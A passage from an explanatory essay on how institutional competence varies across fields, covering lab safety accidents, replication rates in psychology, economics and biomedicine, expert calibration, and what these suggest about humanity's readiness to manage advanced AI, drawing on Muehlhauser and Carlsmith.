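# How institutional competence varies across fields and what it predicts about handling dangerous technologies

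## What institutional competence means and why it was asked about AI

Institutional competence is how reliably an organization or a field achieves its goals, given the difficulty of the task. It varies a great deal within a single society. The world's airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Governments do much worse at a related duty that looks easier. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the state where a crash happens must investigate it and report the causes so that others can avoid the same accident. States have agreed to do this and safety experts want them to, but they completed only 63% of the reports in line with the treaty for investigations between 2019 and 2023.

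The economist Richard Nelson (2002) treated this kind of unevenness as a puzzle in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*. He contrasted the rapid progress of computing and some branches of medicine with the schooling of children, the rehabilitation of criminals and the management of firms, where he saw little improvement. Progress is also uneven within professions. When he wrote, doctors had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer. National wealth or talent cannot explain such differences, because they occur within the same country and sometimes the same hospital. Money explains some of them. Drug companies, for example, do little research on certain tropical diseases because they expect little profit from it. But many other problems have stayed unsolved even though solving them would have made someone a fortune.

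### Research competence and safe handling

Research competence is skill at a field's main task of producing correct findings or working inventions. Safe handling means keeping a hazardous technology from causing serious harm through accident, theft or misuse. An organization can be competent at research without handling its hazards safely, and a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University was a small, clear example in January 2010.

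The laboratory belonged to a program on detecting explosives, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, and its work included making and studying new explosive compounds. A fifth-year doctoral student and a first-year student wanted a single batch of a nickel compound large enough for all their tests, so they made about 10 grams. Their professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and none of the students investigators later interviewed knew of it as a strict limit. The two had found that small amounts did not explode when wet, and they assumed the same of a large amount. The product detonated while the fifth-year student was stirring it without goggles, and he lost three fingers and injured an eye. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the causes to every level of the university's safety management and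 to the funder, which had set no safety rules for the work (*Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*).

One accident is weak evidence about a profession, but there are signs that academic chemistry as a whole checks its findings more closely than its hazards. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) cites a survey of chemistry journals that found 107 mentions of 11 compounds known to be dangerous, and only one article that gave any warning about them. In another study it reviews, 18% of academic researchers said they assessed risks, compared with 43% in industry and 36% in government. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may well be lower. Nobody has collected complete data on accidents in academic laboratories, so it is impossible to say how much harm the difference does.

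### Why difficulty has to count

A raw success rate depends on both an organization's skill and which tasks it takes on. Suppose two engineering firms each take on 100 jobs. The first takes 80 easy jobs and 20 hard ones, and succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for 78 successes. The second takes 20 easy jobs and 80 hard ones, and succeeds at 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for 51 successes. The second firm is better at both kinds of work but has far fewer successes because it took on more hard jobs.

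The remedy is to compare fields whose problems are similarly hard, which requires a measure of difficulty that is independent of the success rate. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because a problem's difficulty is used to explain a field's failure while that failure is the only evidence of the difficulty. Nelson suggests a way to avoid this. He proposes that know-how advances quickly where people can run well-defined experiments and get sharp, reliable feedback on the results. Feedback, meaning information on whether a judgment or action was right, helps people learn when it is quick and clear. Sailors and their doctors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is the same substance on every ship and they could see whether sailors fell ill. A teaching method is much harder to define and test. It may work in one classroom and fail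 in the next for reasons nobody recorded, and its lasting effects may take years to appear.

Feedback of this kind is a useful guide to difficulty because an observer can check for it without knowing whether a field has succeeded. The guide is rough, though, because people can change how much feedback they get. Aircraft engineers, for example, built wind tunnels so they could test a design before anyone flew it. Aviation therefore looks like an easy problem today partly because of earlier competence.

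### The question as Muehlhauser put it

Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this kind of thinking to AI in October 2014. MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, had begun in 2013 to study how policy-makers handled earlier risks. In MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), Muehlhauser asked how anyone might find out whether humanity is competent enough to manage artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant roughly a machine able to do ordinary human jobs. He was most concerned about AGI that could improve its own design. He wrote that he "wouldn't put a two-year-old in the driver's seat" of a backhoe, even though it is a powerful and useful machine, and he felt much the same about present-day humans and AGI. Despite this bleak view, he called the question unsettled and said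 it would take at least a book to answer.

Muehlhauser's main example came from a meeting where prominent people in science, technology, finance and politics discussed big ideas for improving the world. Someone proposed that countries copy one another's best practices. For instance, some countries treat every adult as an organ donor unless the person opts out, and the speaker treated it as established that this greatly raises donation rates. Everyone agreed that other countries should do the same and that it would never become standard practice, and the conversation moved on. In Muehlhauser's view, a civilization that cannot manage such a simple change is poorly placed to manage AGI, which looks far harder.

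The example is weaker now. Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have all changed their laws from opt-in to opt-out in recent years, according to the academic news site The Conversation. The evidence that the change works is also much less clear than the people at the meeting supposed. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed experiments and comparisons between countries and over time. They found higher donation rates under opt-out rules, but counted the rule as one factor among many. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, however, tracked donation from deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched, and found no increase in any of them. Doctors often consult the family even under an opt-out law, and the family can refuse, according to the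 Max Planck Society's *Organ donation*. An analysis of 24 countries, described in the University of Nottingham's *Opt-out organ donation policies are reducing the amount of living donors* (2025), suggests that opt-out rules may also discourage living donors and fail to improve the total supply.

So some of what looked in 2014 like a failure to adopt an obvious reform was people misjudging the reform. This weakens the example more than the argument, because reforms that experts agree on do go undone, as the missing crash reports show. But anyone who offers such a case as proof of incompetence first has to show that the reform works and that it addresses the hard part of the problem.

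Muehlhauser also gave a counterexample to his own view. An observer in 1950 might reasonably have predicted that humanity lacked the competence to avoid all-out nuclear war for the next half-century, but humanity did avoid it, "if only barely". In a footnote he raised the more general possibility that competence keeps up with capability, because people may have to become more careful when a technology makes them much more powerful.

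The absence of nuclear war is real but weak evidence of institutional competence. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 61% chance of getting through fifty years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 95%. Survival is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely in the careful world as in the fairly reckless one.

### Difficulty and competence as separate questions

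MIRI's essay divides the subject into two questions. The first is how hard it will be to control AGI, and in what ways, and the second is whether civilization will be competent enough to handle a problem of that kind when it arrives. Muehlhauser briefly described three sources of difficulty. Some of the technical problems are new, so nobody has a record of solving them. There may be few chances to get them right, whereas people usually succeed after dozens or hundreds of failures. Developers also compete with one another. An arms race has the same structure as an example he borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that hockey players left to themselves seldom wore helmets because going without gave a slight edge, although nearly all of them would have voted in secret for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

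He said that his pessimism about competence came from combining many rough models of how the world works, much as a person would to guess whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony will come first. He offered no single argument, which is honest but makes his conclusion hard for anyone else to check. He also warned that neither difficulty nor competence is one-dimensional. A problem can be technically easy but politically hard, and different parts of a civilization are good at different things and improve at different speeds.

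The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later gave the same split a more exact form. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls the technical facts that decide how hard it is to keep AI under control the "problem profile". The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid disaster. The overall chance of avoiding it is then a sum over all the possible problem profiles:

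P(avoiding failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(avoiding failure, given that profile)

Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and civilization would succeed 95% of the time if it is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. The overall chance of success is then 57.5%. If an institution has only faced easy problems, its good track record is evidence about the 95% figure but provides hardly any about the 20% figure.

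Carlsmith divides competence into three abilities: developing new AI capabilities safely, judging how much risk a given step involves, and holding back when a step is too dangerous. In his analogy, explorers in a cave full of toxic slime need a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to find it, and the self-restraint to wait. The lamp and flashlight don't help explorers who won't wait. Research competence contributes directly to the first two abilities, but there is no obvious reason it would make anyone more willing to stop.

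### What there is to measure

Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI listed studies of roughly the kind he had in mind, as a starting point for the investigation. Several examine when experts judge and predict well, on the reasoning that a civilization does better when its experts can foresee what an intervention will do. Others collect technological disasters or test rival theories of why complex systems have accidents. Two deal with cooperation between countries, including why the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) won wider support than the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. One examines the cognitive biases that distort judgments about catastrophic risks. Another, Sztompka's *Civilizational Incompetence* (1993), blames the slow recovery of Eastern Europe after communism on a deep cultural legacy, including weak entrepreneurial and civic habits. Such an explanation may account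 for a whole society doing badly, but it is less useful for explaining why a society's airlines do well while its schools do not.

The list omits studies of whether published research holds up and of how well organizations are run. Adding them gives four kinds of measure. Researchers repeat published studies with new data and count how many findings reappear. They compare experts' judgments and forecasts with what happened. They score organizations on their management and their preparation for emergencies. And they count serious accidents per flight, operation or hour worked. Repeated studies are most informative about research competence and accident rates are most informative about safe handling, while judgment and management plausibly matter to both.

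Counting accidents works for airlines because they fly often. For rare catastrophes, the count stays at zero until the first one happens, and the arithmetic about nuclear war shows how little a zero proves. Safety researchers therefore also study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. About three years before the explosion at Texas Tech, another student in the same research groups mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into safer portions. The student who was later injured saw this happen. But nobody reported the incident outside the groups, and it led to no written rule. The CSB concluded that written procedures on the danger of large batches might have made the later accident less likely. Chemical companies, by contrast, use reports of near misses to track how safe they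 are, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*.

Whether people report a near miss depends heavily on safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that shape how an organization treats hazards, warnings and errors. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) describes it more bluntly as the importance of safety "relative to other priorities". The council observed that professors in university laboratories have great autonomy, that some regard inspections as an obstacle to research, and that students hesitate to raise concerns because they depend on these professors for money and careers. Safety culture is hard to measure because most people will say they care about safety. In a small Canadian survey that Ménard and Trant discuss, 88% of laboratory staff called safety a high priority in their labs, but 27%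 said they never assessed the risks before starting work.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Much of the disagreement about AI and institutional competence is about which reference class to use. Muehlhauser wrote that if humanity is on course to handle AGI as well as it handled CFCs, there may be more urgent things to work on. If AGI is instead the kind of problem that people routinely fail at, they need to start earlier and spend more. An AI company could be classed with university laboratories, because it does research at the edge of what anyone understands, or with airlines, because it sells a service to millions of people who expect it to work. Airlines had many crashes to learn from before they reached their present safety record, but Muehlhauser doubted that AGI developers would get many tries.

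## How often research findings hold up in different fields

The replication rate is the share of published findings that reappear when a study is repeated. It doesn't depend on what the original researchers or their reviewers thought of the work. Since 2015, large teams have measured it in psychology, economics, cancer biology and several other fields. By the most common definition of success, their figures range from 20% to 62%, partly because the teams chose and repeated studies in different ways.

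### How a replication project works

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) drew its studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Coordinators released the articles in small batches, in order of publication, which limited the teams' freedom to pick findings they expected to fail. Each team chose an article that suited its expertise and, by default, repeated the last experiment in it. Before collecting data, the team chose one key result to test. It then asked the original researchers for their materials and their criticisms of the plan, registered the plan publicly, ran the study and posted the data. Another analyst redid the statistics.

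The three journals had published 488 articles that year. Coordinators offered 158 of them for replication, and teams finished 100 in time. Many of the articles that no team chose required special equipment or hard-to-find participants, so the sample leans towards studies that are easier to repeat.

Replicators also have to decide how many people to test. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect (p < 0.05). Statistical power is the chance that a study will reach significance when there is a real effect of a given size. The psychology replications had an average power of 92% to detect the effects in the original papers, so if all 97 original positive findings had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again. But original estimates tend to be too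 high, and a study needs about four times as many participants to detect an effect half as large.

### How the criterion changes the rate

Whether a finding counts as replicated can depend on the criterion. Suppose a psychologist finds a correlation of 0.40 among 40 people (p = 0.01), and a second team tests 80 people and finds 0.15. The simplest criterion is whether the second result is significant in the same direction, and the finding fails because p is about 0.19. Another is whether the original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the new data. The finding fails again, because that interval runs from −0.07 to 0.36. But if the researchers pool the two samples, the combined correlation is about 0.24 and significant (p = 0.01), which counts as a success.

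The finding also passes a test that Leek, Patil and Peng (2015) proposed in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*. They asked where the second result should fall, given that chance affects both studies. For correlations, the 95% prediction interval is

z ± 1.96 × √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes and z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) is a transformed version of the original correlation r. In this example z is 0.42 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.82, or from 0.03 to 0.67 after converting back to correlations. The second team's 0.15 is inside it.

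In the real data, the replication rate also depends on the criterion. In the psychology project, 36% of the replications were significant in the original direction, and 47% had a confidence interval that contained the original effect. The replicating teams judged 39% of the attempts successful, and 68% of the effects were significant when the original and replication results were pooled. Leek and colleagues counted 77% of the replications as within or above the prediction interval.

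The 77% comes from the most lenient of these measures. A small original study produces a wide interval, so an imprecise finding is hard to contradict. In the example above, the finding would have passed even if the second team had found a correlation of 0.04, which is close to zero. Some actual findings passed although the replication found an effect in the opposite direction. Still, about 23% of the replications fell below the interval, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone.

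A different reason the 36% is harsh is that even flawless replications would not all reach significance. When Leek and colleagues simulated 100 perfect versions of the project, assuming the original effects were correct, between 66% and 89% of the results were significant. Because 36% is far below that range, chance in the replications can't explain most of the failures.

### Results by field

Economics experiments held up better at first. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two top journals and found a significant effect in the same direction in 11 of them. Much of the same team later repeated 21 social science experiments for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018). Although the new samples were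 on average about five times as large as the originals, eight of the findings failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Even the findings that were real seem to have been exaggerated, because the team estimated their true effects at 71% of the published size.

Cancer biology was much harder to check. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. Many original papers left out details of the method, and some authors did not share data or materials. Of the positive effects originally reported with numbers, 43% reappeared with statistical significance. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original. Findings of no effect held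 up more often (11 of 15 by the same criterion), but a replication can appear to confirm a null result because it is too small or too noisy to detect an effect.

The largest recent project is part of SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports completed replications of 164 papers from a random sample drawn from 54 journals. Some teams collected new data, and others tested the claims on existing data that the original researchers had not used. About 49% of the papers replicated when judged by statistical significance. Under 12 other criteria, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

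In July 2026 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, reported the lowest rates of all. It repeated experiments that used one of three common techniques: a test of whether cells are alive, a measure of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The coordinators assigned each experiment to three laboratories without telling them which paper it came from or what the original result was. Of 45 experiments with at least one valid repeat, 9 replicated by statistical significance.

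| Field | Project | Sample | Significant in the same direction | Range across other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Open Science Collaboration | 100 studies from 2008 | 36% | 39–68% |
| Laboratory economics | Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 experiments from 2011–2014 | 61% | 67–78% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 experiments from 2010–2015 | 62% | |
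| Cancer biology | Errington and colleagues | 97 positive effects from 2010–2012 | 43% | 3–79% |
| Social and behavioral sciences | Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers from 2009–2018 | 49% | 29–75% |
| Brazilian biomedicine | Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 45 experiments from 1998–2017 | 20% | 22–44% |

The table is weak evidence for ranking the fields. Economics is near the top, but it had the lowest rate of the six disciplines in the SCORE project, at 42.5%. Education had the highest, at 63.1%, and psychology was at 49%. The SCORE sample included only 13 education papers, and differences as large as these could easily arise by chance (p = 0.76). The earlier economics figure also came from only 18 studies, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 39% to 80%. The two projects covered different kinds of economics too, since the earlier one included only laboratory experiments.

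Replication rates differ more clearly within psychology. In the 2015 project, 25% of findings in social psychology replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology, which studies processes such as memory and attention. Cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under several conditions, which gives a study more statistical power with the same number of people, and their original effects were larger. Both groups work in the same university departments, and some of their findings in this project came from the same journal. Psychology as a whole is therefore too broad a category for describing how reliably its researchers work.

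### Measures for physics and mathematics

Physicists routinely repeat important measurements, which allows a different test of their reliability. They report the measured value of a physical constant with error bars, the range in which they expect the true value to lie, and later measurements show whether it did. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff applied this test to historical values of the fundamental constants in 1986 and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The value is now 299,792.458, which differs from his by about four times his stated error.

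Birge was nevertheless wrong by less than 0.006%, whereas the average effect in the psychology project shrank by half. Physicists were overconfident, but their numbers were very accurate. In 2017, David Bailey compared about 41,000 measurements and found that medical researchers stated their uncertainty about as well as physicists did. Physicists' advantage appears to come mainly from measuring more precisely, and much less from judging their uncertainty better.

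In mathematics, the closest equivalent is formal proof checking. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so formalizing a published proof exposes gaps that referees missed. Sébastien Gouëzel found one in Vladimir Shchur's published proof of a theorem about curved spaces. The two mathematicians repaired the proof and the theorem turned out to be true, so a gap in a proof does not necessarily mean the result is false. It is also hard to estimate an error rate for mathematics from these gaps, because people tend to formalize theorems that are important or in doubt rather than a random sample.

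### Why the rates differ

Low power explains a great deal. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, asked how often a finding would be significant again if someone repeated the study with the same number of participants. Suppose the true effect is z times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The probability that the repeat is significant in the right direction is

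1 − Φ(1.96 − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A finding with p = 0.05 has an estimated effect of 1.96 standard errors. If that were also the true effect, the repeat would succeed half the time. But many such findings come from a smaller effect and a lucky sample. If the true effect is 1 standard error, the repeat succeeds only 17% of the time.

Vu and Faridani estimated how large the true effects in each field are and used these estimates to calculate a weighted average of the probabilities. A finding with p = 0.05 had a 25% chance of replicating in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in the social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. An economics finding needed a p-value below 0.00006 for an 80% chance. The *Nature* and *Science* experiments have the lowest chance here but the highest replication rate in the table. Many of their findings had p-values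 far below 0.05. Replicators in all three projects also chose larger samples than the original researchers, which Vu and Faridani estimate raised replication rates by 30% to 36% compared with same-sized repeats.

Their calculation leaves out fraud, sloppy measurement and the manipulation of data to reach significance, yet it predicted the outcomes of 70 actual replications slightly better than markets in which researchers bet on the results. This is good evidence that small effects and small samples are enough to produce low replication rates without much misconduct, though it does not prove that misconduct is rare. In economics papers that used larger samples, findings with p = 0.05 had a 34% chance of replicating if they came from randomized trials and 43% to 50% if they came from observational data used to approximate an experiment. Sample size depends partly on competence, because researchers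 can choose to run fewer and larger studies, and partly on difficulty, because another hundred mice cost much more than another hundred survey answers.

Replication rates also depend on how plausible the tested ideas were to begin with. Suppose two fields each test 1,000 ideas with 50% power. In the first, 100 of the ideas are true, so researchers get 50 correct positive results and about 45 false ones. In the second, 500 are true, which gives 250 correct positives and 25 false ones. If every positive result is then retested with 90% power, about 49% will replicate in the first field and 82% in the second, even though the researchers were equally careful in both. The first field has a lower rate because it tests riskier ideas. In the psychology project, findings that people rated as more surprising replicated less often, though the correlation was modest (−0.24).

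Incentives make both problems worse. Journals reward new and positive results, and 97 of the 100 original psychology studies reported a positive result. Tyner and colleagues found that about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 social science papers were statistically significant. When journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, a larger share of the findings they publish are due to chance. Brazil's national system for evaluating graduate programs has put heavy weight on journal-based measures of productivity. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative found that results replicated somewhat less well when the paper's senior author had published more in the previous five years. This is consistent with pressure to publish lowering quality, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance, because the team tested many possible predictors.

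The last major difference is how easily other people can check a result. A psychologist can often repeat a colleague's study with a computer and some volunteers. Laboratory experiments are often harder to repeat. In the Brazilian project, laboratories departed from their own registered plans in 95% of the repeats, and reviewers excluded 53 of 143 repeats for reasons such as these departures, small samples and poor records. Different laboratories' repeats of the same experiment agreed with one another better than with the original paper, which suggests a problem with the published results in particular, but the repeats still varied a lot. If competent laboratories working from a shared plan get different answers, a bad result can go uncorrected for years because nobody can tell whether the original or the repeat was at fault.

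### Benchmarks in machine learning

Machine learning researchers made findings easy to check by redefining a result as a score on a benchmark, which is a shared task with a common set of examples and a fixed scoring method. Researchers typically train a system on one part of the data, test it on examples left out of training, and compare its score with those of other systems. Anyone with the data and the system can repeat the test, often within hours.

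*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this practice to the late 1980s. AI researchers had spent three decades pursuing rival theories of intelligence with generous government grants and little oversight. They could not agree on what counted as progress, their projects fell short of the early promises, and funding shrank. The US government then pushed the field towards measurable performance on tasks of military and commercial interest. With a single number to go by, newcomers could see what to work on and funders could see whether their money was achieving anything. Koch and Peterson argue that the field made its most dramatic progress after this change and largely because of it.

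Their history supports Nelson's idea that know-how advances where feedback is fast and clear. It also shows that people can build such feedback for themselves, as aviation engineers did with wind tunnels. But relying on benchmarks narrowed the field. Benchmarks mostly rewarded accurate predictions, so researchers had less reason to care how much energy a system used or whether anyone could explain how it worked. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simulated neurons, gained most from bigger datasets and faster computers, and it crowded out other approaches. Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single very productive crop.

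A benchmark score is also a limited finding, because it may be perfectly repeatable and still be a poor guide to how the system will behave when people use it in situations unlike the test examples. Machine learning could therefore do very well on repeatability while researchers remain ignorant about any quality that no benchmark measures.

### The median researcher problem

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has a different explanation for why whole fields go wrong, which he calls the "median researcher problem". He argues that a field's typical members decide which ideas spread because they far outnumber the outstanding ones, so they write most of the citations and teach most of the students. If typical members can't recognize bad statistics, studies with bad statistics will become popular, even though the best people in the field notice the flaws. Wentworth concludes that a small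 community of unusually able people can outperform an entire field fairly easily, because its typical members are better judges of ideas.

One objection is that a small community has a median member too. If its advantage comes entirely from having abler people, being small adds nothing, and someone still has to show that its members are abler. One reply is that a small group controls whom it admits, so a few leaders can hold everyone to their own standards, while careers in a large field follow incentives that no individual chose. But social psychologists also hire one another and review one another's papers. It isn't clear at what size this kind of control stops working, or why.

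The replication projects are some evidence against the argument's central assumption, that typical researchers can't tell good findings from bad. In the 2018 project by Camerer and colleagues, researchers' beliefs about which findings would replicate were strongly related to which ones did. In Brazil, 70 researchers' forecasts correlated at 0.46 with the strength of the replication results. The formula that Vu and Faridani tested did about as well as the betting markets using little more than the original test statistics, which any trained researcher can read. If ordinary researchers can spot weak findings but still publish and cite them, the problem is more their incentives than their judgment. However, the forecasters were volunteers who may have been better than the median researcher, and averaging many forecasts cancels out individual mistakes.

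There is little evidence so far that eminent researchers produce more reliable findings. In the psychology project, the original team's experience and expertise were almost uncorrelated with whether its finding replicated (−0.07). The strength of the original statistical evidence predicted replication much better. This is only indirect evidence about Wentworth's claim, because a long career is not the same as ability, and he was describing communities rather than single teams.

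A direct test would have independent teams try to replicate findings from small, selective communities and from the wider field, matched by type of question and cost of research. It would also have to include small communities of ordinary researchers, to separate the effect of size from that of ability. Because Wentworth's argument is about which ideas spread, the test would have to track what people believed afterwards too. The argument implies that an able community will drop failed findings sooner, even if it publishes just as many of them. Without such a test, a group that cites the argument in its own favor is assuming what it needs to prove.

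### What the rates cannot compare

The measures in this section have no common scale. Nobody can convert a 36% replication rate into standard errors for the speed of light or gaps per published proof. Even among the replication projects, one team counted papers and another counted separate effects within papers. Both could repeat only the work they had the money, materials and skills for. The cancer biology rate covers only the quarter of planned experiments that the team finished, and the rest might have had a higher or lower rate.

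A higher replication rate doesn't always mean a better field, because researchers could get close to 100% by testing only what everyone already knows. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best rate, and that a field looking for discoveries should expect many false leads. A successful replication also doesn't show that researchers have interpreted a finding correctly, because both studies may share the same faulty measure. A single failed replication is weak evidence against a finding. Vu and Faridani estimate that in experimental economics, a result with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises that chance only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

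None of these rates covers safe handling, which needs its own record of accidents and near misses.

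## How well experts in different fields judge and predict

People who manage a dangerous technology can rarely wait for a finished study before judging whether a valve will hold, whether a patient is infectious, or how much more capable next year's machine will be. Some professions make such judgments very well, and others do little better than chance. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, so researchers compare what they predicted with what happened.

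### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

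Suppose two analysts each answer ten yes-or-no questions and say they are 80% sure of every answer. The first gets eight right and the second gets five. Each correct answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to an analyst's total and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the first averages 0.16 and the second 0.34. Lower scores are better, and the second analyst would have scored 0.25 by saying he was 50% sure of every answer.

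Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. A colleague who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is right nine times in ten, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09 instead of 0.25. The colleague has better resolution, which is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The score can be split into parts:

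Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, so in the rainy city it is 0.25 for both forecasters. The colleague's resolution of 0.16 accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

### Which professions judge well

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau noted that researchers who studied decisions were unimpressed by experts, while those who studied thinking admired them. The first group had mostly looked at people such as clinical psychologists, and the second at people such as physicists. Shanteau proposed that both groups were right about the professions they had studied. He listed weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts among the good performers, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions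 officers and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did well at some of their tasks and badly at others.

He attributed the difference mainly to the tasks. Experts did well when they judged things rather than human behavior, when the thing they judged stayed the same while they examined it, and when similar cases came up repeatedly. It also helped if outcomes were predictable, if experts found out whether they had been right, and if they could break the problem into parts. These features tend to occur together, so we can't tell from his lists which matter most. Weather forecasters are a useful exception because they do well and get feedback every day, even though the atmosphere never stops changing.

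The comparison is flawed because researchers held different professions to different standards. They rated chess masters against other chess players but often compared clinicians with a statistical formula. Chess masters would now fail the second standard too, since they lose to computers. Even so, the clinicians did badly. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, despite using less information. A later experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests one reason. Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each clinician that reproduced how they weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on because, unlike the clinicians, a formula always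 gives the same answer to the same case.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their disagreement about expert intuition. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

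Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands in between.

An expert who lacks skill may feel as sure as one who has it. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he could tell. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ignore an expert's confidence and look at how regular the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

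### Weather forecasters and physicians

American weather forecasters began giving the public numerical chances of rain in 1965, which left an unusually good record of their predictions. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined 24,859 rain forecasts made in Chicago over the four years to June 1976. At almost every level of stated probability, it rained about as often as forecast.

Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published a similar test of physicians in 1981. It covered 1,531 patients who came to a clinic with a cough. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia, and chest X-rays showed who had it. Fewer than 20% of the patients in the group with the highest estimates, about 88%, had pneumonia.

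Feedback probably explains part of the difference. A forecaster learns by the next day whether it rained, but a physician may never find out whether a diagnosis was right because, as *Context Matters in Expert Performance* points out, accuracy is hard to confirm without a definitive test. The physicians may also have had a good reason to overestimate the chance of pneumonia. Missing a case is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so they may have been stating how seriously to take the possibility rather than how likely it was. The same could be true of anyone who is paid to warn about a danger. The evidence is also too narrow to represent all of medicine or forecasting, since it comes from one study of one disease and the Chicago record. Forecasters are worse at predicting hail, for example, than ordinary rain and temperature.

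### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed about the most basic questions, and he wondered what their expertise consisted of (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected about 28,000 of their predictions over roughly two decades. Typically, they gave the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average, the experts were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and specialists did no better than well-informed people outside their field.

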